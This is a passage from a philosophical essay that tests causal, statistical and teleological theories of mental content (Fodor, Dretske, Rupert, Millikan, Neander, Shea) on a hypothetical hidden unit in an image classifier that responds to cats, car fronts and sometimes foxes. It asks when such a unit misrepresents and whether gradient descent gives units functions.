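5. There is a cow outside, and it is night, so the state is correct.

The same steps apply to donkeys in fog, or to anything else that reliably activates the state. Each new cause becomes part of the content, so none of them can produce a mistake. This is the disjunction problem, and its best-known version is in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (Fodor, 1984). The second premise just describes the example, and the fourth is hard to deny, so most philosophers have tried to improve on the first.

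One can also accept the conclusion, as in Baker and colleagues' level of information. This suits a researcher who only wants to know what someone could infer from a unit, but it removes the difference between representing a horse and merely reacting to one.

Replacing causes with information doesn't help with the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove that an information-based account favours contents with "or" in them. If a state is sometimes active for one thing and sometimes for another, and the two never occur together, the probability that one or the other is present is the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is always higher than either.

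For U, we can calculate these probabilities from the mixed collection of pictures used earlier (4% cats, 2% car fronts, 1% foxes and 93% other things):

| Possible content | Probability that it is present when U is active | Correlation with U's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 67% | 0.76 |
| Cat or car | 96% | 0.91 |
| Cat, car or fox | 98% | 0.85 |
| Anything at all | 100% | undefined |

The best content by the middle column is "anything at all", but with that content U would never be in error. Fodor called this kind of probability a correlation, but Roche and Sober point out that statisticians use the word differently. The last column shows the ordinary correlation coefficient, which also takes into account the pictures that fit the content but leave U inactive. Adding foxes to the content lowers the coefficient because U is inactive for 90% of them. U represents "cat or car" by this measure,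 so it is in error when a fox activates it.

The coefficient leaves foxes out only because they rarely activate U. Many people would probably agree with that result, since U's response to foxes looks like a slip and its response to cars doesn't, but a rare response need not be a mistake. A smoke alarm with a failing sensor might go off for only one fire in ten, and it would be correct each time. Another alarm might go off for most burnt toast, and all of those would be false alarms. U is more likely to be active for a fox or a car than for an average picture in this collection, and the statistics show only that the difference is larger for cars.

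### Normal conditions and a learning period

A natural reply is that only some causes determine what a state represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that these are the causes that operate under normal conditions. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean twelve years of growth if the weather was normal. Similarly, only horses activate the horse state in good light and at a reasonable distance, so the cow at night doesn't affect its content.

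Fodor raised two objections. First, if the state is a reliable sign of horses only in good light, we could just as well conclude that it means "horse in good light". Second, even if it does mean "horse" in good light, it might mean something else in the dark, such as "horse or cow". We would still need to explain why the meaning stays the same when conditions change.

A more basic difficulty for U is that a sharp, well-lit photograph of a car front also activates it. Someone who regularly took foxes for dogs in good light might have a representation of the whole dog family rather than just dogs. By the same reasoning, if normal conditions determine U's content, that content should include cars.

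Fred Dretske's theory, published in 1981, had a stricter standard. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state it in terms of probabilities. A state R carries the information that S is the case if, given certain background conditions:

P(S | R) = 1, but P(S) < 1

That is, S is certain when R is active, but not otherwise. U doesn't carry the information that a cat is present, because the probability is only 67%. It doesn't even carry the information that a cat or a car is present. Artiga and Sebastián note that such certainty is very rare in nature. Requiring it also makes mistakes impossible, because a state that carries the information that there is a horse can't be active when there isn't one.

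Dretske therefore limited the requirement to a learning period. A teacher trains an animal, or a child, until a brain state is active only for dogs. This training gives the state its content, and whenever a fox activates the state afterward, it misrepresents the fox as a dog.

Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends. Children use a word correctly, then wrongly, then correctly again, and adults go on correcting themselves. He also argued that a fox appearing just before the training ended would have activated the state, just as one did the day after. So the learner had acquired a state for "dog or fox", and nobody noticed because no fox had appeared during training. It doesn't help to reply that the teacher meant the state to stand for dogs, because the teacher's intentions are themselves about dogs, and the theory was supposed to explain how anything can be about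 dogs.

The objection about when learning ends is much weaker for artificial networks. Training an image classifier usually stops at a definite step, and the weights don't change after that. But the objection about the fox is just as strong. If the training pictures included cars, U was probably already responding to them, so it was never a perfect sign of cats. If they didn't, U might still have responded to a car if it had been shown one. We also can't appeal to a teacher's intentions for U, because it is a hidden unit and nobody specified what it should respond to.

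### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, is that some causal links depend on others. A cow at night activates the horse state only because it looks like a horse. If horses didn't activate the state, cows at night wouldn't either. But someone could learn to recognise cows in the dark and still recognise horses. The link from cows to the state depends on the link from horses, but not the other way round, so the state means "horse".

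Stated more exactly, a state means "horse" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, while the link from horses doesn't depend on the other links.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from horses would immediately break the others.

The last condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. The bell came to cause salivation only because food already did, but salivation doesn't mean "food". A dog could stop salivating at food and still salivate at the bell, so its response to the bell doesn't depend on its response to food in the way Fodor requires.

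The theory gives a plausible result for U and foxes. Foxes presumably activate U because they look somewhat like cats. If we changed U's weights so that cats no longer activated it, foxes probably wouldn't either. But we could probably train U to stop responding to foxes while still responding to cats.

Cars are a harder case. If U responds to them because of superposition or an accident of training, we could remove its link to cats or its link to cars without affecting the other. U then meets the conditions for neither "cat" nor "car", because each activates it whether or not the other does. Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* discusses this kind of case, in which laws connect several ordinary properties to a single symbol.

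If U responds to both because they produce the same pattern in the layer below, its links to them depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from activating their jade state would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. Neither link is more basic, so the state can't mean either mineral alone. It can't mean "jadeite or nephrite" either, since breaking the link from one mineral would also break the link from the pair.

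In both cases, cats don't take priority over cars under the theory. They would only if cars activated U because they resembled cats, as foxes do. Fodor claimed only that his conditions were sufficient for having a content, so U might have a content that they don't identify. But then the theory doesn't explain what units like U represent, and those are the units that most need explaining.

A researcher could test for this kind of dependence in an artificial network by changing its weights, but the result may depend on which weights change. Suppose U gets its input from units for pointed ears and whiskers. Removing those connections would stop both cats and foxes from activating U. Suppose also that another unit in the layer below is active only for cats. Giving it a large negative weight into U would stop cats, but not foxes, from activating U. U's response to foxes therefore depends on its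 response to cats by the first test but not by the second. Choosing the first test because foxes activate U only when the network mistakes them for cats would assume that U already means "cat".

Researchers can also set U's activation to 8 by hand, whatever the picture shows. This is another cause of U's activity that doesn't depend on cats. Taken literally, then, the second condition rules out every unit in every artificial network. Philosophers have made the same objection using the example of electrodes in the brain.

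### The best statistical match

Later theories drop Dretske's demand for certainty and compare probabilities instead. On these theories, a state represents the thing that matches it best, and is in error when something else activates it. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, uses mutual information, a measure of how much one event reveals about another. For U to represent cats, it would have to meet two conditions:

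P(U active | cat) > P(U active | anything else)

P(cat | U active) > P(cat | any other unit active)

Cats must activate U more reliably than other things do, and U must be a better sign of cats than other units are.

Comparing how reliably different things activate U rules out disjunctive contents such as "cat or car". In the mixed collection, U is active for 90% of cats and 80% of cars, so it is active for 87% of things that are either. That figure is a weighted average of the other two, so it can't be higher than the figure for cats alone. Among cats, cars, foxes and their combinations, cats therefore activate U most reliably, so U represents "cat" and is in error when a car activates it.

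But U counts as representing cats only because 90 is more than 80. If a little more training changed the figures to 85% for cats and 86% for cars, U would count as representing cars instead, and its responses to cats would become the errors. Artiga and Sebastián give a similar example from colour vision. Different mixtures of light can affect the eye in the same way, so people see them as the same colour. If a brain state responded slightly more often to one mixture than to another, it would count as representing only that one, although it seems more natural to say that it represents both.

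Comparing U with other units can also rule out both cats and cars as its content. If another unit is active only for cats, it is a better sign of cats than U is, so U can't represent cats. U can't represent cars either, because cats activate it more reliably than cars do. The rule also prevents any two units from having the same content, since each would have to be a better sign of it than the other. If the brain keeps several copies of each dedicated unit, as most localist theories assume, at most one copy of each could represent anything.

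Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, likewise considers both how reliably a thing causes a state and how reliably the state indicates the thing. Among the events causally related to a state, he counts as relevant those with "the highest statistical dependence with the neural states under all stimulus conditions". The phrase "under all stimulus conditions" is meant to stop the content from changing with the dataset, as U's best label did between the mixed collection and the street images. But there is no obvious way to list all the conditions or to say how often each occurs.

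In 1999, Robert Rupert proposed that a state represents the kind of thing that has activated it most reliably over an individual's life. Suppose a state was active on four of six encounters with one kind of thing, three of three with another, and one of four with a third. It represents the second kind, although the first activated it more often in total. Rupert restricted the theory to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. Cows at night aren't a natural kind, so they can't be part of the content. But cars don't seem to be one either, so the theory would exclude them too, and U would represent cats however reliably cars activated it.

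Rupert allowed a state to represent several kinds if they activated it about equally often and much more often than anything else did. If we count cars as a kind, U fits this description well, with rates of 90% for cats, 80% for cars and 10% for foxes. Rupert's theory would then give the intuitive answer that U represents cats and cars, and that its response to foxes is an error.

Artiga and Sebastián argue that this still doesn't distinguish a state with two contents from a state that has one content and is often mistaken. Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator has a brain state R that makes it avoid bees. Each kind of insect activates R in 60% of encounters, and 40% of the insects the predator meets are bees and 60% are droneflies. So when R is active, the insect is a bee only 40% of the time. By Rupert's rule for ties, R represents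 both insects. But the predator has reason to avoid only the bees, since droneflies would be a safe meal. The most natural explanation is that R means something like "bee" and is mistaken most of the times it is active.

The best match can even be the dronefly. When droneflies are common, looking like a bee protects bees less, so bees might evolve to look different. The predator could then respond to droneflies more reliably than to bees. Rupert accepted this kind of consequence in a similar case, where females of one species respond more often to males of another species than to males of their own. But accepting it here would leave the predator's behaviour unexplained, since droneflies are edible and a state that meant "dronefly" would be a poor reason to avoid them.

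U could be like the predator case. It might represent cats and misrepresent most cars as cats, or it might represent both cats and cars. The figures of 90% and 80% fit either possibility. Statistical theories improve on Dretske's original definition by allowing some mistakes, but they exclude mistakes that are too common.

### The layer below

Perhaps R represents neither insect and means "bee-looking thing", which would make it correct every time. But if R represents the look of a bee because it matches that look better than it matches bees, it might match the pattern of light on the predator's eye better still, and would then represent that pattern instead. Philosophers call this the distality problem, because the theory needs to pick out a distant cause, such as a bee, rather than one nearer to R.

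Roche and Sober show why the nearer cause usually wins. Suppose a horse produces a certain pattern on the retina 80% of the time. A brain state is active 95% of the time when the pattern is there and 5% of the time when it isn't, whether or not there is a horse. Its probability given a horse is:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

This is an average of 95% and 5%, so it must be below 95%. The state therefore matches the pattern on the retina better than it matches the horse. The same holds for any other numbers, as long as the horse affects the state only through the pattern.

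The problem is especially clear for U, which is active exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs from the layer below is more than 5. This condition has a correlation of 1 with U's activity, compared with 0.91 for "cat or car". If the best match determines content, U represents the state of the layer below and never misrepresents it.

Roche and Sober tested eight basic ways of defining content by probabilities, together with 240 combinations of them. A definition passed if it gave the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. The definition on which a state represents whatever is most probable when the state is active can rank the horse above the retinal pattern, but it always ranks "horse or cow" above "horse". Most of the other basic definitions can rank "horse" above "horse or cow", but then they rank the retinal pattern above the horse. None of the 248 solved both problems.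 They did find an unusual measure based on squared probabilities that passed, but it failed a slightly stricter version of the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober conclude that the familiar purely statistical theories fail, but not that all such theories are hopeless.

A researcher labelling units can avoid the distality problem by considering only things that appear in the pictures. That is reasonable, but the researcher's choice, rather than the statistics, then rules out the layer below. Eliasmith tried to build the restriction into his theory by saying that a state can't represent anything the system computes it from. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computation as the processing of representations, which would make the theory circular. The rule also fails to exclude candidates outside the system, such as things that look like faces, and it excludes too much within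 the brain, because some brain states do represent other brain states.

### Mistakes that make a unit look polysemantic

Methods that name units by what activates them have the same difficulty with mistakes. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen make this point in a dialogue between an AI safety researcher and a philosopher. They imagine a network that cleans up noisy pictures and has an internal pattern of activity for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network activates the horse pattern and cleans up the picture as though it showed a horse.

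A researcher who listed everything that activates this pattern would find horses, cows at night and perhaps other things. The pattern would look polysemantic, although in this example it represents only horses and sometimes activates by mistake. Wentworth and Petersen conclude that researchers need to know what training optimised the pattern to do, which is an appeal to function. Wentworth adds that this may not be the right approach, but that it at least allows for mistakes.

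The example shows that correlation can't distinguish a unit with several contents from a unit with one content and some errors, but not how many units called polysemantic are of the second kind. Errors are a plausible explanation when the extra triggers are dark, blurred or partly hidden, but less so when they are clear pictures of something common in training. Since the dronefly shows that even frequent, strong responses can be errors, we can't tell whether a response is an error from the pictures alone.

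Several readers replied that there is a simpler test, and one suggested that a state is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose you see the animal outside your window and then shine a torch on it. If you thought a brown coat and black and white patches were equally likely, "horse or cow at night" describes your state well, and you made no mistake. If you confidently expected a horse, the torch shows that you were wrong.

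This is a good test where it applies, because it distinguishes two contents that cover exactly the same triggers. It applies fairly well to Wentworth and Petersen's network, whose output is an estimate of the clean picture. If the network draws a mane on the cow, we can compare its output with the original. It is much less clear what U predicts, because its network maps a picture to a label and receives no further information about the animal.

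Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, use a similar idea to argue that such networks don't represent anything in the full sense. If someone paints wrinkles on a young face and a network labels it "old", they argue, the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, since it correctly detected wrinkles. A person who takes a rope for a snake, however, expects it to move or bite and so can discover the mistake.

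To show how a network could do the same, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated a small circuit with one unit for salt and another for sugar. White grains can activate the salt unit. If the grains then don't taste salty, an error unit inhibits the salt unit. The circuit can correct itself this way without a person pointing out the mistake. But the correction depends on a unit that represents "salty", and the disjunction problem arises for that unit too. If something else also activated it, we would again have to decide whether its response was an error or its content was broader.

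Other replies questioned whether a unit is the right place to look for mistakes. One reader pointed out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with units for combinations such as "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement. Each unit would respond to several things without any of those responses being an error, as in superposition. Another noted that later layers might correct for a cat detector that also responds to raccoons, in which case the detector's responses wouldn't show that the whole network confuses the two. The same reader warned that the response to raccoons might be an artefact of how the researcher found the detector.

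### Possible contents for U

Statistics rule out most contents for U. In the mixed collection, 93% of pictures show something other than a cat, car or fox, but less than 2% of the pictures that activate U do. So there is no reason to think U represents submarines or tulips. The remaining candidates are cats, cars, "cat or car", some shape that both have, and the state of the layer below. U may also represent nothing by itself.

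Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of result is progress. In the discussion under Gualtiero Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argued that none of the proposed relations, informational or otherwise, picks out contents as specific as those people attribute to mental states. Eric Thomson replied that information is necessary for content, and that nobody should reject it just because it isn't sufficient. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, is more optimistic, arguing that statistical relations, together with how well a system categorizes things, can account for mistakes without appeal to selected functions.

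Thomson's position fits U best. Information narrows U's possible contents to a short list, but choosing one of them requires a standard for when U's activity is a mistake. Measuring how well U sorts things into categories wouldn't provide that standard, because someone would first have to decide whether U's task was to pick out only cats or both cats and cars.

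## Function: what a unit was selected or trained to represent

A smoke alarm's response to burnt toast is a mistake, however often it happens, because people install smoke alarms to detect fires. Something can also have a function without being designed. Nobody designed hearts, but a heart that can't pump blood is failing to do what hearts are for. If units can have functions in the same way, U could misrepresent a picture even though nobody decided what it should respond to.

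Philosophers call theories based on this idea teleosemantics. These theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, or on the function of whatever uses it, and that a state misrepresents when it fails at that function.

### Functions without a designer

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two things are true:

1. Z is a result of X's being there.
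2. X is there because it does Z.

The heart's pumping meets both conditions, while its thumping meets only the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright later conceded. A man grips a pole, and an electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip allows the current to flow, and he is still gripping because the current flows, but conducting electricity isn't what his grip is for.

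Most later definitions avoid this by requiring selection. In 1991, Karen Neander defined a body part's function, roughly, as whatever earlier parts of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for it. This allows for malfunction, because the function depends on what earlier parts did. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Functions can also lapse, so some philosophers count only recent selection. Penguins' flippers, for example, descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight.

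Selection also explains how the predator that avoids droneflies as well as bees can be in error about droneflies. Its ancestors benefited only from avoiding bees, so its brain state can have the function of responding to bees, even if droneflies activate it more often.

### Four versions of the theory

Fred Dretske turned to functions after his proposal about a learning period. In his later work, a state R represents C if learning recruited R to cause some movement because R indicated C. Suppose one of a bird's brain states tends to be active when there is a fly nearby. Pecking at those moments brings food, so learning connects the state to pecking. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains that Dretske distinguished two causes of a later peck. The triggering cause is the state becoming active. The structuring cause is the fact that the state indicated flies, and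 this fact both explains why the state controls pecking at all and determines its content.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, a signal's content depends mainly on whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. In the past, diving in response to the splash helped beavers, and so helped preserve the habit, only when there was danger. The splash therefore represents danger. This would be true even if most splashes were false alarms, as long as enough were correct for the beavers to benefit. Millikan's theory therefore doesn't need the certainty that Dretske's earlier definition required.

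Neander's theory depends on what produces the signal. A visual system S represents C by producing R if it meets two conditions:

1. Natural selection favoured S for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured S for producing R in response to something nearer, such as a pattern of light, it did so because responding to the light was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

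The first condition is more restrictive than it looks, because selection can favour a system for responding to C only if C was able to cause the response. The second condition addresses the distality problem.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with a task that the whole system performs. A task function is an outcome that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. (An outcome that a designer intended also counts.) An internal state a carries information about a condition b if the state changes the probability of the condition:

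P(b | a) ≠ P(b)

The difference must hold for a reason that extends to new cases, not by coincidence. A state carries information about many things in this sense, but it represents the one whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system succeeds at its task.

Shea's example is a simple machine that moves along a line until it reaches a charger. One component's activity depends on the machine's position, and another's depends on the charger's location. A third component takes the difference, which sets the machine's speed. The first component's activity also correlates with the activity of sensors on the machine's edge. But that correlation explains how the machine reaches the charger only if we add that the sensors' activity correlates with position. So the first component represents position, even though it correlates more closely with the sensors' activity.

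### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers usually test these theories on the frog, which snaps at whatever activates the retinal cells that respond to small, dark, moving things. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described the frog's visual system in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Millikan about the frog.

Suppose an experimenter throws a small dark pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it. Whether the frog's visual state is mistaken depends on the theory:

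| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Is it mistaken about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | A fly, food or a small dark moving thing, since the state indicated all three | Undecided |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Shea | Roughly, food at a particular place | Yes |

Millikan holds that the response in the frog's eye represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. On Neander's theory, it can't represent food, because the frog's eye can't detect nutrients. The eye would respond in the same way to a fly with no nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. For Shea, the response represents food because the frog's task is to feed itself. A correlation with food explains the frog's success directly, while a correlation with small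 dark things explains it only if we add that such things are usually food.

Neander's answer allows for error, though it may not seem to. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. These are neither small nor suitably dark and moving, so the frog's state misrepresents them on Neander's theory too.

Millikan's answer has the opposite problem of putting too many conditions into the content. Snapping at a fly didn't help a frog if the fly carried a disease or sat next to a hungry crow. Critics argue that, on her account, the content should therefore be something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby", which is implausible.

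Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures, shows the disagreement more clearly. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things activate and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. On Millikan's, it represents the absence of predators, and she accepts this. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would eagerly go to it.

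Neander's theory better explains why the kimu would run to the flag and why frogs snap at pellets, while Millikan's better explains why these habits lasted. *How Frogs See the World* proposes settling such disputes by checking which contents fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, since intuitions about frogs are a poor guide. The test is sensible, but it may not favour one theory if scientists want to explain both why animals behave as they do and why the behaviour lasted.

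### The indeterminacy objection

Fodor thought the example of the frog showed that functions are too vague to determine content. If flies and small dark moving things always occurred together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. We can describe the frog's detector as for either, and nothing in its history makes one description more correct than the other.

The usual reply is that selection can favour one effect without favouring another that always accompanies it, as with the heart's pumping and thumping. This handles side effects but doesn't help with the frog. The frog got food by detecting something small and dark, so both the target's appearance and its being food contributed to the frog's survival.

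Neander had raised this difficulty with the example of a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, so the antelope can live on higher ground, where better grass improves its health. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, so a theory of content needs a way to identify which effect in such a chain determines content.

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* divides the objection into two problems. The horizontal problem, a version of the distality problem, is that either an insect or the light it reflects could explain why selection favoured the system. The vertical problem is that the same insect has many properties that could explain this, such as being small, nutritious and not poisonous.

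Artiga thinks Millikan has solved the horizontal problem. Once the signal was active, the animal still needed an insect in order to eat, but it didn't need a pattern of light. The insect also had to be small enough to catch, nutritious and safe to eat, so the vertical problem remains.

Artiga's solution adds a step to Millikan's theory:

1. List the properties that explain how the user of the signal succeeded in the past.
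2. For each pair of properties on the list, ask whether one explains the presence of the other.
3. The content is the property that best explains why the others occur together.

The main example is neurons in dragonflies that fire only when a target of the right size moves in the right direction. They guide the dragonfly's attack, which succeeds about 95% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the target is small, why it flies and why it is nutritious, whereas neither its size nor its nutritional value explains the other. So the neurons represent mosquitoes. By the same reasoning, a toad's state represents flies, and it misrepresents the target when the toad snaps at a piece of cardboard.

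In reality, dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and other insects. Being a mosquito doesn't explain the presence of an aphid, so no single property explains all the rest. The content is therefore "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on. Artiga accepts this and suggests "bug" as a close enough translation. This is reasonable for dragonflies, but only because English has a word that roughly covers the list.

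The solution requires some explanations to be objectively better than others, not just more satisfying to people. Artiga points out that this assumption is common in theories of function, which already depend on what explains a trait's survival.

### Does gradient descent give a unit a function?

Evolution didn't produce U. Its weights come from gradient descent, which *The New Associationism* (2026) describes as the standard way of training a network. At each step, the change in a weight w depends on how that weight affects the error:

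change in w = −η × (∂E / ∂w)

Here E is the error on the network's outputs, η is a small positive number that sets the step size, and ∂E/∂w is how fast the error would rise if w alone increased. If a larger w would reduce the error, w increases.

A trained weight therefore has its value largely because of its effect on the error. This looks very much like Wright's second condition, that a thing is there because of what it does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that what a set of weights does to reduce the error fixes its function, much as evolutionary history fixes the function of a perceptual state on Neander's theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a similar view to large pre-trained models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They hold that an internal state has content if it has the right causal or informational relation to something in the world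 and a function it acquired through selection or learning.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use an imaginary network that produces credit scores to show why training history might matter. If its designers had trained the same program on different data, it could have assessed people's political affiliation instead. A customer who watches the network calculate a score of 550 sees only one number turn into another, and nothing in that arithmetic makes 550 a judgment about credit.

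The comparison with evolution is not perfect. There is usually only one network, it doesn't reproduce, and its units don't obviously compete with one another.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection doesn't need reproduction or a population. It requires only that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. The example is a lock with 23 letter wheels. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a particular phrase by chance. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the phrase takes about ten minutes. The letters end up in place because they were right, even though there was only one lock.

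Arthur includes neural networks among his examples of cumulative selection, and they fit most of the description. Weights change soon if they leave a large error and little if they leave a small one, and each step is small enough to keep most of the progress so far. Whether neural networks meet the first condition is less clear. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, but each step goes in a direction calculated to reduce the error. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also compares gradient descent to natural selection, but calls it a "highly directed" form.

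A unit can probably have a function even if training calculated its improvements instead of selecting among random changes. Randomness matters to biologists because it shows that adaptation doesn't need foresight. A function needs only the right link between what a thing does and why it is there, and calculating the improvement makes that link tighter. Some philosophers also accept a broader notion of selection for brains. Justin Garson has argued that keeping some connections between neurons and losing others should count as selection even if nothing is copied.

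Units may even compete, in a sense. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) points out that all the hidden neurons in a layer learn from the same remaining error. Those that happen to start with more useful weights change faster. As they improve the output, less error remains for the others to learn from, and a few neurons end up contributing most of the improvement.

A more serious objection is that the error is measured on the whole network's output. Thousands of units contribute when a network labels a cat correctly, so it may seem arbitrary to give U a function of its own. But natural selection also acts on the survival of whole organisms, and biologists still say that hearts are for pumping. Gradient descent assigns credit more finely than evolution does, because it calculates a separate number for each weight. That number depends on the values of all the other weights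 at the time, just as the usefulness of a heart depends on having lungs.

Shea's theory mostly avoids this objection because the task function belongs to the whole system, and U's own weights don't need one. The classifier's task is to label pictures, and U gets its content from the correlation that helps explain how the classifier succeeds.

### Objections to relying on history

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects to teleosemantics in general, arguing that selection can favour a state for guiding behaviour only in a system that already uses such states, so teleosemantics can't explain how representation begins. This seems less troubling for artificial networks. Before training, U's activity already affects the output through later layers, though not in any useful way, and training can start from there without anything in the network having content.

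Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a different objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that any account of how words or states connect to the world, including one that appeals to selection history, is only more words and so can't supply the connection. That is true but doesn't count against the theory, because a theory can explain the connection without supplying it, just as a description of how hearts pump blood can be correct without pumping any.

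The best-known objection is that history seems irrelevant to what a state means now. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident to form an exact copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks just as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart, but Swampman has no history of selection. According to teleosemantics, none of his thoughts are about anything. The theory also implies that if a network's random starting weights happened to match the trained weights of U's network, its copy of U would do everything U does but represent nothing.

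Many people find this hard to believe. Defenders reply that such coincidences don't happen, and that a theory should explain the states that really exist. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the case as a reason not to rely on evolutionary history alone, and also allows functions to come from learning, design and the stabilising of successful behaviour. On this view, a system without a past could acquire contents once it started to learn from feedback.

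Buckner goes further and bases content on the system's likely future instead of its past. On this view, a state's content is whatever the system would come to track better as it corrected its own errors. If further training would weaken U's response to foxes but not to cars, that would be evidence that only the response to foxes is a mistake. However, a classifier stops correcting its errors when training ends, so it is unclear whether its units would then have any content.

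### U's training history

If gradient descent does confer functions, U's content depends on which of its responses reduced the error during training. We can see how by following two of U's weights.

Suppose one unit in the layer below U detects pointed ears and has an activity of 1 for cats and foxes and 0 for cars. Another detects headlights and has an activity of 1 for cars and 0 for cats and foxes. The training pictures are the mixed collection, with four cats, two car fronts and one fox in every hundred. At some point in training, a slight increase in U's activity would reduce the error for cats and cars and increase it for foxes. Multiplying the size of the benefit by the number of pictures gives the push on each weight (leaving out η, and assuming that other pictures have no effect):

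| Pictures | Number | Change in error per unit of extra activity in U | Push on the weight from "pointed ears" | Push on the weight from "headlights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 4 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Car fronts | 2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Foxes | 1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The weight from the pointed-ears unit increases, so U will respond more strongly to foxes as well as cats, even though every fox picture pushed that weight down. U responds to foxes only because their ears are like cats' ears, just as a heart makes a thumping sound only because it pumps blood. Responding to foxes was never useful, so U's response to them is an error.

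The weight from the headlights unit increases because of the cars, so U's response to cars is not a by-product of its response to cats. U therefore has a second function, and its activity is correct for a car front as well as for a cat.

If U had been trained differently, the same response to cars would be a mistake. If extra activity in U had increased the error for cars by 0.1, the push on the headlights weight would have been −0.2. Any response to cars left at the end of training would then come from U's starting weights or be a side effect of its response to cats. The response might also have helped early in training and become harmful once other units learned to recognise cars. It would then be like a penguin's wing, and whether U still had the function would depend on how recent the selection has to be.

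The four theories still disagree about how to describe what U was trained for. U can respond only to what is visible in a picture, so on Neander's theory it represents the look of a cat and the look of a car front. On Shea's theory, and probably on Millikan's, it represents cats and cars, because these are what the network had to label correctly. If U responded to a photograph of a realistic toy cat, the response would be correct if U represents the look of a cat but wrong if it represents cats.

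In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to a real trained system that turns words into lists of numbers. Mallory's conclusion is similarly modest, that the lists represent facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this account, the list for "cat" would describe how people use the word, not what cats are like.

Artiga's extra step doesn't reduce U's two functions to one. Being a cat explains the whiskers and the pointed ears, and being a car explains the headlights and the grille, but neither explains the other. The result is a list, as with the dragonfly's prey, except that no single word covers both items the way "bug" covers the prey.

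The list could still describe either two contents or the single content "cat or car". U's history can help here too, because it includes how each response reduced the error. In a classifier with separate outputs for cats and cars, U's activity was useful because it helped to raise the correct output in each case. These two different benefits support two functions. If the network's only task had been to warn drivers of anything that might be in their driveway, cats and cars would have required the same output, and U would have been useful in the same way for both. The best description of its function would then be "cat or car".

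## Why the training objective does not settle what a unit means

Even if U's content depends on the network's task, as in the driveway example, we can't read that content off the training objective, the quantity that training pushes the network to improve. The objective scores the network's outputs, and a hidden unit affects that score only through the weights that come after it. If we change a unit and those later weights together, the score can stay exactly the same while the unit responds to different things.

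### Rotating the hidden layer

Take a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no activation function. The input x₁ is 1 if the picture contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ does the same for cars. Each hidden unit copies one input, and each output copies one hidden unit:

h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂

cat output = h₁ and car output = h₂

One hidden unit responds only to cats and the other only to cars. Now rotate the hidden activity by about 37 degrees, by changing the weights that lead into the hidden units:

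h₁ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

h₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

Then undo the rotation in the weights that lead out of them:

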